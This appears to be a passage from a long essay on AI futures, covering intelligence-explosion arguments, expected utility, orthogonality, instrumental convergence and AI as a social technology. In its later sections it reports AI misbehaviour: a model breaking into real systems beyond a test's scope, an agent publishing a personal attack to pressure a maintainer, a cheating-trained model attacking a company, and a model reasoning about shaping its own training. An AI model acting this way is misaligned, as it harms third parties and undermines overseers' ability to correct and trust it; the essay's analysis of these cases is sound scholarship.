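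The ratio is hard to estimate for AI software because some algorithms help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. Davidson gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes small runs 1.1 times as efficient and large runs 4 times as efficient. If a company discovers the technique and then buys a thousand times more computing power, it may credit the whole fourfold gain to the technique. During an intelligence explosion, computing power would barely grow, so the technique would help much less. Davidson thinks the error is probably small because he guesses that companies measure progress every few months. He asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

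Thorstad's third reason is that any process has bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of the steps in an algorithm become instant and the rest can't be sped up, the algorithm runs only ten times faster. The same arithmetic applies to a laboratory that has to wait for chips or electricity. This rules out unlimited growth, but neither camp's predictions depend on it, since a tenfold speedup would still mean a decade of AI research every year.

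Physics and cost also limit growth. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them closer makes them overheat, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. Thorstad is surely right that growth must eventually end. But a human brain runs on about as much power as a dim light bulb, so today's data centers can't be close to the limit of how much intelligence a given amount of electricity can produce.

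The last and most important reason is that more computing power doesn't bring proportionally more intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains at chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and finding oil.

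For chess and Go, though, the straight line comes partly from the scale. Elo points measure players' strength, and a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, whether the players are beginners or champions. A program that gains 400 points a decade therefore multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by about ten every decade, which is exponential growth. Thorstad would reply that believers in explosive growth should name a scale on which intelligence grows that way and explain why that scale measures the ability to design AI. This is a fair demand, and I. J. Good's successors have mostly not met it.

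Thorstad is at his best when he answers specific arguments for self-improvement. The philosopher David Chalmers defended the claim that more intelligent designers always build proportionally more intelligent systems. His evidence was that Turing, who was not so different from an average person, designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, and that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and couldn't have designed a computer either. Bostrom supported his claim that improving machines becomes less difficult by supposing that their capability had doubled every eighteen months with roughly constant effort, but for chips the effort had risen eighteenfold.

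Thorstad shows that the best-known arguments for an intelligence explosion were weak, but not that an explosion is unlikely. The ratio that determines whether one occurs could still be above 1, and he was writing before AI did much AI research.

### Limits outside the machine

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on the ratio. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they allow that AI methods might improve very quickly. But they argue that a new method changes nothing until somebody turns it into a product and other people reorganize their work around it, and that each stage has its own limit on speed.

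Their historical example, from the economist Paul David, is electricity. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, productivity hardly improved. Factory owners who only installed electric motors gained little. The benefit came once they had redesigned their buildings around production lines, given workers more freedom and changed how they hired and trained them, all of which they had to learn by trial and error.

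Medicine can be slower still. The company Epic sold hospitals a program to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is a good clue but comes too late to be useful. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare driverless cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in hours by playing against itself. The cars took more than two decades because they had to learn on roads with people on them.

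The newsletter AI as Normal Technology argues that many of the limits on AI are external, so an AI can't overcome them by improving its own design. This is a strong objection to the optimists, since even a superhuman chemist would have to wait for drug trials. It works less well against the catastrophists, because a machine that breaks into computer networks doesn't need their owners to adopt it. Most of these delays are also short in the AI industry itself, where the people who invent a method, build the product and use it at work may sit in the same room.

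Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the newsletter that people shouldn't become more sympathetic to their view when a new model disappoints, or less sympathetic after a breakthrough. This is consistent, since they expect AI's effects to be slow whether or not the technology improves quickly. But it means few observations could prove them wrong in the short run.

### Whether the path is fixed

Some optimists think people can't change the outcome. In 2025 Mechanize, a San Francisco start-up that wants to automate every job, published an essay called *The Future of AI Is Already Written*. It argues that nobody chooses the order in which technologies arrive, because each depends on earlier ones, and that competition will make somebody take each step once it becomes possible. It concludes that people can hasten full automation or leave it to others, but can't prevent it.

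Mechanize's founders only partly accept the shared premise. Two of them, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, have argued that AI will advance along with the wider economy rather than in a sudden explosion inside a laboratory. They still expect a historic threshold, but they expect competition to bring it about.

*Technological determinism* is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. The usual evidence for it is that inventors working independently keep inventing the same thing. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, both filed patent papers for a telephone on February 14, 1876. Historians and sociologists of technology have argued against determinism for decades, mostly by looking closely at inventions that seem inevitable in hindsight.

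Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker examined the bicycle's development in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984). Young men liked the high-wheeled bicycle partly because it was dangerous, and women and older riders avoided it for the same reason. The air tyre was introduced to reduce vibration, which racing cyclists didn't mind, so they laughed at it until it began winning races. Ruth Schwartz Cowan found something similar with refrigerators in American kitchens. Gas models were silent and had few parts that could break, but General Electric and its rivals had far more money to develop and advertise electric ones.

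These cases show that people had a say in what kind of bicycle or refrigerator they got. They are weaker evidence that a society can reject a technology altogether. Human cloning is better evidence, because nobody is known to have cloned a person, although scientists cloned a sheep in 1996. But a country that refuses AI might fall behind its rivals, a risk it doesn't run by refusing to clone people.

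Missiles grew steadily more accurate, and the trend looked natural. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of missile guidance, Donald MacKenzie argued that such trends last partly because people expect them to: engineers aim for the next point on the curve, and governments fund the work so as not to fall behind. The belief that AI will soon improve itself may work in the same way. If Landau-Taylor is right about how the AI companies began, this belief has already brought them a good deal of money.

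The two camps don't share a belief in determinism. Yudkowsky and Soares call for a worldwide halt, which would be pointless if nobody could choose. They think people can still change the future but will lose that ability once superintelligence exists. Mechanize thinks people have already lost it, and Narayanan and Kapoor think people will keep it for as far ahead as anyone can usefully plan.

### What opponents agreed on in 2025

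In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a single year. Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay *AI as Normal Technology* the same month. In July, people from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. That November they listed what they agreed on in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk.

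The *AI 2027* team conceded in a statement that AI is a normal technology for now. They would expect it to stop being one when "strong AGI" arrives, or perhaps somewhat earlier. By this they mean AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and cheaper, including learning new jobs and working with others. Although they expect an intelligence explosion, they accept Thorstad's point about bottlenecks. Until strong AGI arrives, automating one part of AI research speeds up the whole, but not dramatically, because progress still depends on the parts that humans do.

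Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if anyone builds and deploys strong AGI within the next ten years, the world won't be normal and their view will have failed. They don't expect this, because they think such a machine would need long experience of the world, not just training in a laboratory. They acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Both sides agree that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one.

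"Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology", written jointly by people who disagreed about almost everything in the long run, forecast that AI might beat experts on nearly all existing tests by 2027 or 2028. Yet none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They thought the world in early 2029 would probably look much as it did in 2025, with humans doing most of the work and AI unable to "independently discover new science". They were all too cautious about new science, since AI systems were proving important new theorems by 2026, about a year later.

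### The evidence of 2026

The best evidence on self-improvement comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. From August to October 2026, a small METR team examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its employees. Lorica (2026) summarizes the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and growth in its computing power didn't explain this. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. It saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

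The estimate is rough: it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the tests, and falls to 1.4 if one includes models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take part of the argument on trust.

Five days later the AI Futures Project rewrote its forecasts. Its members had moved their dates later during 2025, and *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had found AI progressing at about 65% of the speed in their scenario. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had made their dates only slightly earlier. But 80% of a doubling is a speed-up of about 1.7 (two to the power 0.8), and even their most aggressive model had given less than a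 4% chance of that by November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that in 2027 an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, unless somebody deliberately slows progress. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

They were right to take METR's report seriously, and several of their simpler projections gave similar dates. But the report influenced them more than anything else, and if they had used its lower figure of 1.4, the speed-up due to AI would have been about 1.3.

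Training models to reason at length could also explain the doubling. On *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread opened in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast that year, when the company started training them this way. AI agents were then too weak to have contributed much to the faster improvement. Improvement in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, and the company may have gotten the same benefit from the same method a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) lends this some support, as it found acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

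OpenAI's more recent figures are harder to explain this way. The company published how well thirteen of its models predicted a fixed set of its own code after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Training in reasoning comes later and can't affect the score directly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the models' errors have been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than they did from 2022 to 2025. So OpenAI seems to have sped up a second time. More computing power or better data might account for it, and we can't tell from the figures alone how much of the work AI did.

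In early December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms, rather than more computing power, account for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, which is less than outsiders had assumed. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) (roughly, "Anthropic says most Claude models this year took under 10²⁶ operations to train"), Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish inferred that if AI does more of the research on algorithms, progress may speed up even if training runs don't get much bigger.

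Progress in algorithms weakens the argument from physical limits, at least for the next few years, because a company can copy an algorithm in seconds but needs years to build a chip factory. Bottlenecks remain, since researchers need computing power, which Kaplan still calls perhaps the most important resource, to test new algorithms. We also can't tell from this progress whether humans or machines found the algorithms.

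Better data may also explain some of the improvement. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined publicly known training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public data from each of those years. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models made it only 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used ten million times fewer operations than 10²⁶, so the balance may be different at the big companies. If it is the same there, an AI improving its successor will need to find or produce good data, which is much easier in mathematics than in medicine.

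The 2026 evidence as a whole makes it hard to maintain that AI contributes little to its own improvement, but it is still unclear whether the gains will keep compounding. METR's range runs from almost no speed-up to nearly a tripling, and calculating r in the model above requires both the speed-up and the increase in the machines' intelligence, measured on an agreed scale.

Outside the AI companies, economic figures still looked ordinary in the spring of 2026. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) noted in May that American economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. Even radiologists, whose work had seemed easy to automate, were growing in number and earning higher wages. Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites an older study, which found that 40% of American adults used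 generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours and raised labor productivity by less than one percentage point.

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect ordinary economic growth early in AI's adoption, as factory owners in 1900 would have with electricity. So would *AI 2027*, which accepted in 2025 that AI would spread gradually through the economy until strong AGI arrived. Ordinary growth is therefore evidence against anyone who promised quick riches from the AI of 2026, but it doesn't favor either of the other two views.

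## Agency as the pursuit of a goal

Faster progress would produce more capable machines, but it wouldn't determine what they do with their abilities. To predict that, optimists and catastrophists both assume that a mind has goals and a separate ability to work out how to reach them. On this view, someone could change the goals without changing the ability, which would serve the new goals equally well, just as a good taxi driver can find whatever destination the passenger chooses.

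Optimists expect people to be the passengers. Catastrophists fear that the taxi will have a destination of its own by the time anyone gets in. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of a textbook on AI safety, even sort the dangers this way. In their scheme, misuse is what happens when people with bad aims use AI, and misalignment is what happens when the AI's own aims are wrong. (They keep a further category for harm that nobody aims at, such as mass unemployment.)

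### Expected utility and the money pump

Decision theorists have an exact version of the picture. An agent gives every possible outcome a number, its *utility*, which measures how much the agent wants it. For each action, the agent multiplies the utility of every outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

It then takes the action with the highest total, the *expected utility*. Suppose a robot has to deliver coffee, and U is 10 for hot coffee, 6 for lukewarm coffee and 0 for no coffee. According to P, the lift has an 80% chance of getting the coffee there hot and otherwise gets stuck, so its expected utility is 8. If the robot takes the stairs, the coffee always arrives lukewarm, for a utility of 6, so it takes the lift. If P gave the lift only a 50% chance of working, the lift's expected utility would be 5 and the robot would take the stairs,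 even though U, which represents what it wants, would be the same.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent's preferences fit this formula exactly when they meet four conditions, which the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) sets out in *There are no coherence theorems*. *Completeness* means that, given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Transitivity* means that if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C. *Independence* means that a preference between two options stays the same when each is mixed with the same chance of a third option. *Continuity* means that no outcome is so good or bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

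People who break these conditions can lose money. For example, a café customer might prefer tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and be willing to pay £1 to swap any drink for one she prefers. If she starts with tea, the owner can swap it for cocoa, the cocoa for coffee and the coffee for tea, collecting £1 each time. She then has the tea she started with and £3 less, and the owner can repeat the swaps. Philosophers call this a *money pump*.

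The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2007 that any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is open to losses of this kind. A capable AI would notice the losses, correct whatever caused them, and so end up maximizing expected utility. This became a standard argument among people worried about AI, and Thornley thinks Omohundro's paper was its source.

### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

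Expected utility theory puts no limit on what an agent wants. U could reward hot coffee, cures for cancer or the number of paperclips in the galaxy. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* makes a similar claim about real minds, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. The usual defence goes back to David Hume. What an action will lead to is a question of fact, and facts alone cannot determine what anyone should want. A mind could therefore keep getting better at predicting the results of its actions without changing its goals.

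A chess program can use the same search to pursue opposite goals. It scores the positions that possible moves lead to, and if a programmer reverses the sign of the score, it will look for ways to lose. The altered program would play to lose even if Kantians are right to object that a sufficiently rational being would recognize what is right and be moved by it.

The better objection is that orthogonality concerns which minds are possible, not which ones companies will build. A language model has no single line of code that holds its goal. It picks up its abilities and inclinations together, from the same text and training, so some combinations may be much more likely than others. Further training can still shift either one more than the other. Anthropic trained a variant of its Claude Opus 4.8 model to cheat on tasks, then put it in a simulation where the only way to succeed was to attack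 another company. The attack was deliberately easy, so the test measured willingness rather than skill. The variant attacked in 38% of runs and the ordinary Opus 4.8 in none.

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different goals have the same reasons to gather resources and keep themselves running. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's example is a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. The argument has four premises:

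1. The AI has a goal that concerns how the world turns out.
2. It can foresee how its actions affect its chance of reaching that goal.
3. For most such goals, having more resources, staying switched on and keeping the same goal all raise that chance.
4. Nothing else it wants outweighs this.

The conclusion is more alarming when the goal is larger and the AI has longer to reach it. A robot that wants coffee on the desk within five minutes might resist someone who reaches for its off switch, but it would have no use for a power station. A robot that wants as much coffee as possible on as many desks as possible, forever, would find a power station very useful. Catastrophists therefore need to show that AIs will have ambitious goals, or that many modest goals add up to something similar.

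### Tireless assistants

Optimists talk about goals less often, but they rely on them whenever they describe what AI will do for us. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen promises every person an AI assistant that is "infinitely patient" and "infinitely helpful". An assistant can only be helpful over a long piece of work if it pursues an aim, notices when it has gone wrong and tries something else. Yet Andreessen also insists that AI "doesn't want" anything and has no goals, because it is no more alive than a toaster.

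Such assistants already exist. Anthropic (2026) mentions an AI agent that runs a profitable shop in an office, and OpenClaw, software that gives an AI broad permission to act on its owner's behalf. It also mentions an OpenClaw agent that published a personal attack on the volunteer who maintained a programming project, to make him change his mind after he rejected its contribution.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of Mechanize, reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The book cites AI models that blackmailed people, cheated on coding tasks, flattered users and praised Hitler as evidence that AIs have "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that these behaviours are all distinctly human, so they support a theory of "human drives" instead. They don't suggest that AIs might have no drives.

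They also expect AIs to pass through a stage in which they can resist human control in some circumstances but not others. They compare AIs at this stage to Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which can't take over the world. So both sides expect AIs to have motives and sometimes defy us, but they disagree about whether those motives will be familiar and whether people will have time to correct them.

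The best argument Barnett and colleagues make is against comparing AI training to evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would love ice cream, so nobody can predict what a trained AI will want. But natural selection could only adjust our genes, which contain none of what a person learns in a lifetime. Training directly adjusts every connection in an AI's network. Barnett and colleagues think this is closer to a child's upbringing. They conclude that "you do get what you train for," just as a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

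This is a weakness in the evolutionary analogy, but controlling the connections directly does not give us control over motives. Training rewards what the AI does, and different motives can lead to the same behavior. An honest student hands in the same exam as one who is afraid of getting caught. Barnett and colleagues reply that we could be equally suspicious of a coworker who brings cookies to the office, since a poisoner would bring them too. We trust the coworker partly because we have met a lot of people, and hardly any were poisoners. Millions of people now have some experience of AIs too, which should give us some reason to trust them, though most of that experience comes from situations where the AI had little to gain.

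A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the essay argues that the danger never depended on AIs being alien, because a superintelligent human would also be dangerous. Barnett and colleagues say that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should accept AIs that are morally similar to them, but many people would accept neither.

### What a utility function explains

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that the money pump does not force every capable mind to pursue goals. If he is right, the shared premise needs other support. His example is a robot that only twitches. It perfectly maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to the exact sequence of twitches it makes and 0 to everything else. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point about any agent, since some utility function always ranks what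 it did above everything else it could have done.

Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces Shah's argument to two premises. Any behavior maximizes some utility function, and not all behavior is goal-directed, so maximizing a utility function doesn't make something goal-directed. Even the café customer could be consistent if she enjoys swapping drinks. The owner takes advantage of her only if she cares which drink she ends up with, and the coherence argument has to start by assuming that an AI cares about outcomes in the same way.

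Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that the theorems don't settle the matter, but thinks Shah goes too far. An observer may be able to describe an agent as coherent when it isn't. But an agent whose preferences really do conflict gets less of what it wants, so it has a reason to make them consistent. On this view, the money pump argument identifies a pressure toward coherence but doesn't prove that agents will be coherent.

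Training also pushes AIs toward pursuing goals. AI companies reward models for results, such as a program that passes its tests, and a model that only twitched or went round in circles would score badly. This is the best reason to expect AIs to pursue outcomes, and it doesn't depend on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

Thornley challenges the formal argument differently, by denying that preferences have to be complete. Someone may be unable to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If she were merely indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. If she still can't choose, she has what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*, and no utility function can represent her preferences.

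She could lose a dollar by trading the egg and a dollar for the album, then trading the album for the egg alone. She can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, she refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. Thornley shows that if she knows which trades are coming and can think ahead, this policy protects her from every money pump of this type and never makes her act against a preference.

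A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* objected that Thornley would need a more compelling case against completeness, and called the title plainly wrong. The title is provocative, but the egg and the album are enough to show that a mind can avoid the money pump without maximizing anything. Thornley has since proposed using such gaps in preference for safety, by training AIs to have no preference between being switched off sooner and later, so that they wouldn't spend resources to prevent shutdown.

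Fleck might have called the utility function a convention, like the chemists' choice of 16 as the atomic weight of oxygen. An observer can always choose a utility function, but learns something only if it predicts behavior the observer hasn't yet seen.

### Goals and staying alive

Andreessen's remark about the toaster resembles a more careful view called *enactivism*, which holds that minds arise from what living bodies do to keep themselves going. The biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch set it out in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). Enactivists often use the example of a bacterium that swims towards sugar. The bacterium must constantly rebuild itself and will die if it runs out of energy, so some things in its surroundings are good for it and others bad. Sugar is food because of this need, not because of anything in its chemistry. A thermostat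 keeps a room at 20 degrees, but the goal belongs to whoever set the dial, since no temperature is good or bad for the thermostat itself.

Ezequiel Di Paolo found a gap in this account in 2005. A cell either holds together or falls apart, but this alone doesn't explain how things could be going badly for a cell that is still intact. Di Paolo added that an organism must detect when it is drifting towards breakdown and act to avoid it. The enactivist can then argue that a goal is something a being can fail at by its own standards, and that only a being whose existence depends on its own activity has such standards. The enactivist can add that a computer program isn't such a being, because people pay for its electricity whether or not it does well.

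The second step is the hardest to accept, because people pursue many goals that do nothing to keep them alive, and some die for them. Enactivists reply that habits and social identities also need constant upkeep and can collapse. This is plausible, but it makes machines harder to exclude. An AI agent that had to pay for its own servers from a shop's profits, for example, would also need constant upkeep and could collapse.

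### Acting without a plan

Hubert Dreyfus objected to the picture of the mind as a planner in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and later work. He started from Martin Heidegger's observation that a carpenter at work doesn't think about the hammer, let alone calculate how to swing it, and notices it mainly when it breaks. Dreyfus thought most skill is like this. Beginners follow rules and work towards explicit goals, while experts see what the situation calls for and do it. He and his brother Stuart had the chess master Julio Kaplan play at five seconds a move while adding numbers read aloud about once a second. Kaplan still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master, though he could hardly have been planning much.

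The anthropologist Lucy Suchman reached a similar view by watching people struggle with a photocopier at Xerox's research centre in California. The machine's help system was designed on the assumption that users were following a plan, and it inferred which step they had reached from the state of the machine's doors and trays. It had no access to what they said to each other about what had gone wrong, so it often gave instructions for a problem they didn't have. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), Suchman compares a plan to the route a canoeist works out before running rapids. The plan helps the canoeist start in the right place, but getting through depends on responding to the current.

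Dreyfus and Suchman criticized programs that searched for a plan and then carried it out. Language models instead produce each piece of text in response to everything that came before it. Apart from lacking a body, they are more like Suchman's canoeist than the coffee robot. But the canoeist does get down the river, so a mind that improvises can still be very good at reaching a particular goal.

### Goals without an owner

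Buddhist philosophers also reject the idea of a lasting self that owns the goals. In the *Questions of King Milinda*, the monk Nagasena asks the king which part of his chariot is the chariot. The king admits that it is neither the axle nor the wheels, and that "chariot" is a convenient name for the assembled parts. Nagasena says the same of persons. There are sensations, thoughts and desires, each caused by other such states, but no further self that has them. Desires come and go, and people suffer when they mistake them for the fixed purposes of a fixed self.

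If this is right, an intelligent agent need not try to preserve its current goals. However, instrumental convergence doesn't require a self. An AI could want its successor to pursue the same goal even if it didn't expect to be around for the results, just as someone does when writing a will.

Thomas Doctor, Michael Levin and colleagues developed the Buddhist view into a proposal for AI in *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (2022). They measure an agent by how far its concerns reach in space and time. A bacterium cares about the sugar nearby and the next few minutes, while a human cares about people far away and events after their own death. They argue that intelligence grows with this reach, which they call *care*. They recommend the bodhisattva's vow to seek awakening for the sake of all sentient life as a principle for designing AI.

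Under this proposal, a highly intelligent agent would also be compassionate, which would contradict the orthogonality thesis. But an AI that wanted to fill the galaxy with paperclips would have very wide concerns without being compassionate. The proposal is more convincing as advice about what to build than as a forecast of what companies will end up with.

### Goal-like behavior in the incidents of 2026

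Daniel Dennett offered a way around all these objections. His *intentional stance* means predicting what something will do by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. This is the easiest way to predict a chess computer's moves, whether or not the computer really wants anything. If an AI behaves as though it has a goal, both camps can set aside the question of what it really wants. But the stance is more useful the more accurate its predictions are, and AI models now do enough on their own for us to check some of those predictions.

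In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The prompts told the models to find a piece of hidden information and said they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 worked on the task for nearly 1,900 actions. It needed an email account to publish a piece of software, which led it to look for a phone number and then for money. Nobody had suggested any of these intermediate aims. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale, and anyone who assumed that the model wanted to finish its task would have predicted it fairly well.

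Other findings fit a fixed goal much less well. Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three steps earlier. An agent determined either to finish the task or to obey would have acted the same way in both cases. Anthropic calls this difference a "momentum effect", and Suchman would probably have recognized it.

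The model's view of the facts also seems to have depended on its task. Of the material it saw during the incident, it clearly described only about 1% as signs of the real internet. When Anthropic showed the same material piece by piece to fresh copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. The coffee robot's estimate of whether the lift works doesn't depend on its goal of getting hot coffee, but Mythos 5's estimate of whether it was in a simulation may have depended on what it was trying to do. Another possible cause, Anthropic suggests, is that its models train largely in simulations and so tend to assume they are in one. Anthropic's researchers disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

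*Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* (2026) distinguishes knowing what an action would lead to from acting on that knowledge. Mythos 5 often had the knowledge, since it sometimes admitted when asked that it might be doing real harm, and then carried on. Only a clear statement that it was on the real internet reliably deterred it from its original approach.

This case gives Barnett and colleagues some support. Anthropic had built exercises that rewarded a model for giving up when a task was properly blocked, but left them out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. It now thinks leaving them out was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behavior. So training did shape the model's inclinations. But Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of misbehavior this serious, and it never found a single root cause.

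None of the models seemed to have a goal beyond the assigned task. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or to work with other agents, and one model tried several times to abandon the exercise. The aim came from the prompt, and prompts can make an aim more or less dangerous. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* (2025) found that the goals written into GPT-5's instructions significantly influenced how deceptively it behaved. This should worry an optimist who wants tireless assistants, because an assistant can do serious damage by trying too hard at what it was asked to do. It gives less support to the catastrophists' argument, which depends on goals that outlast the task and that the AI would protect from its developers.

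A report from Apollo Research in October 2026 comes closer to that. While reading through routine tests of a Chinese model, Højmark and Newman noticed that it occasionally considered how its actions might affect its own training (*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, 2026). It reasoned, for example, that training could reinforce a bad action and make similar actions more likely later. Nobody had prompted this, and the tests didn't mention training. The model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, but Højmark and Newman warn that a model could use the same reasoning to protect bad goals, by behaving well in training so that training wouldn't change those goals.

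The model reasoned this way only occasionally, and a model may write down a thought without having a stable goal behind it. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that this reasoning grew out of elaborate reasoning about how to earn rewards during training. The idea may also have come from the model's training data, since the internet contains much writing by catastrophists about machines that protect their goals. In that case, the model would have learned to think about itself from people who already knew what to look for, much as a new member of a thought collective does.

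## AI as a separate being or as a social technology

An AI can protect its goals only if it is a distinct entity that has goals. Optimists and catastrophists usually assume that it is, and picture AI as a new kind of individual that humanity will have to live with. Andreessen expects a tireless servant, Verdon and bayeslord expect a successor, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect something that will kill us to get our resources. Narayanan and Kapoor meant this when they wrote that utopians and dystopians both treat AI like a separate species. The remark fits Andreessen least well, since he compares AI to a toaster, but he also describes it as infinitely patient, as if it were a person.

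The comparison of AI to a separate species is older than the two camps. In Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell quotes Vinge's 1993 warning that a superintelligent machine would no more be our tool than humans are "the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". He also quotes an ending of *AI 2027* in which the machines keep bioengineered creatures that are to humans "what corgis are to wolves". But these comparisons leave out that AI learns from books humans wrote and that humans rent it out by the month.

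### How a language model condenses other people's writing

Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans developed the main alternative in a *Science* paper, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025). They call the discussion of large models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived" and put the models in the same class as writing, print, markets and bureaucracies.

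The argument that AI is a social technology starts from how developers make a language model. They collect an enormous amount of text that people have written and break it into short pieces. The model estimates how likely each piece is to follow the ones before it, and whenever it predicts badly, training slightly adjusts the numbers inside it. These numbers become a compressed record of patterns in the text. Thousands of paid workers then rate the model's answers, and developers use the ratings to adjust it again. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is therefore getting help from thousands of earlier job applicants and from the workers who rated answers, without seeing any of them.

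The record is *lossy*, meaning it leaves things out and nobody could recover the original from it. Prices are lossy too. A baker needs to know what flour costs, but not whether it went up because of a drought or a rail strike. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought markets worked because prices condense so much knowledge into one number. Election results and government statistics do something similar. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as social technology*, also describe an example among macaques, which exchange signals of submission and so keep track of who would probably beat whom without remembering every fight.

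Shalizi (2025) defines a cultural technology as one that changes how people pass on what they know, as printing did. A social technology organizes relations between people, including millions who will never meet. Farrell and colleagues think language models are both, because they condense what people have written and let other people rearrange and use it.

They argue that so many people see a being instead because large systems are hard to think about, so we turn them into characters. We talk about what the market wants, and the law treats companies as persons. On this account, chatbots are the successors to "Hercules, Anansi, and Peter Rabbit". This could explain why the premise is so common outside the two camps. It doesn't show that the premise is false, though, since people also talk about what their dogs want and are often right.

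### Who gains and who gets misdescribed

Anyone who thinks of AI as a market or a bureaucracy will first want to know whom it benefits. Farrell and Shalizi give the example of grain in nineteenth-century Chicago, which traders sorted into a few grades so that buyers could order it without inspecting it. Grading helped trade, but it also helped the owners of the grain elevators, who bought from farmers and could mix good grain with poor until the blend only just qualified for a better grade. The farmers felt robbed but had trouble explaining how, because the system looked purely technical. Farrell and Shalizi expect people to have the same trouble explaining what AI is doing to them.

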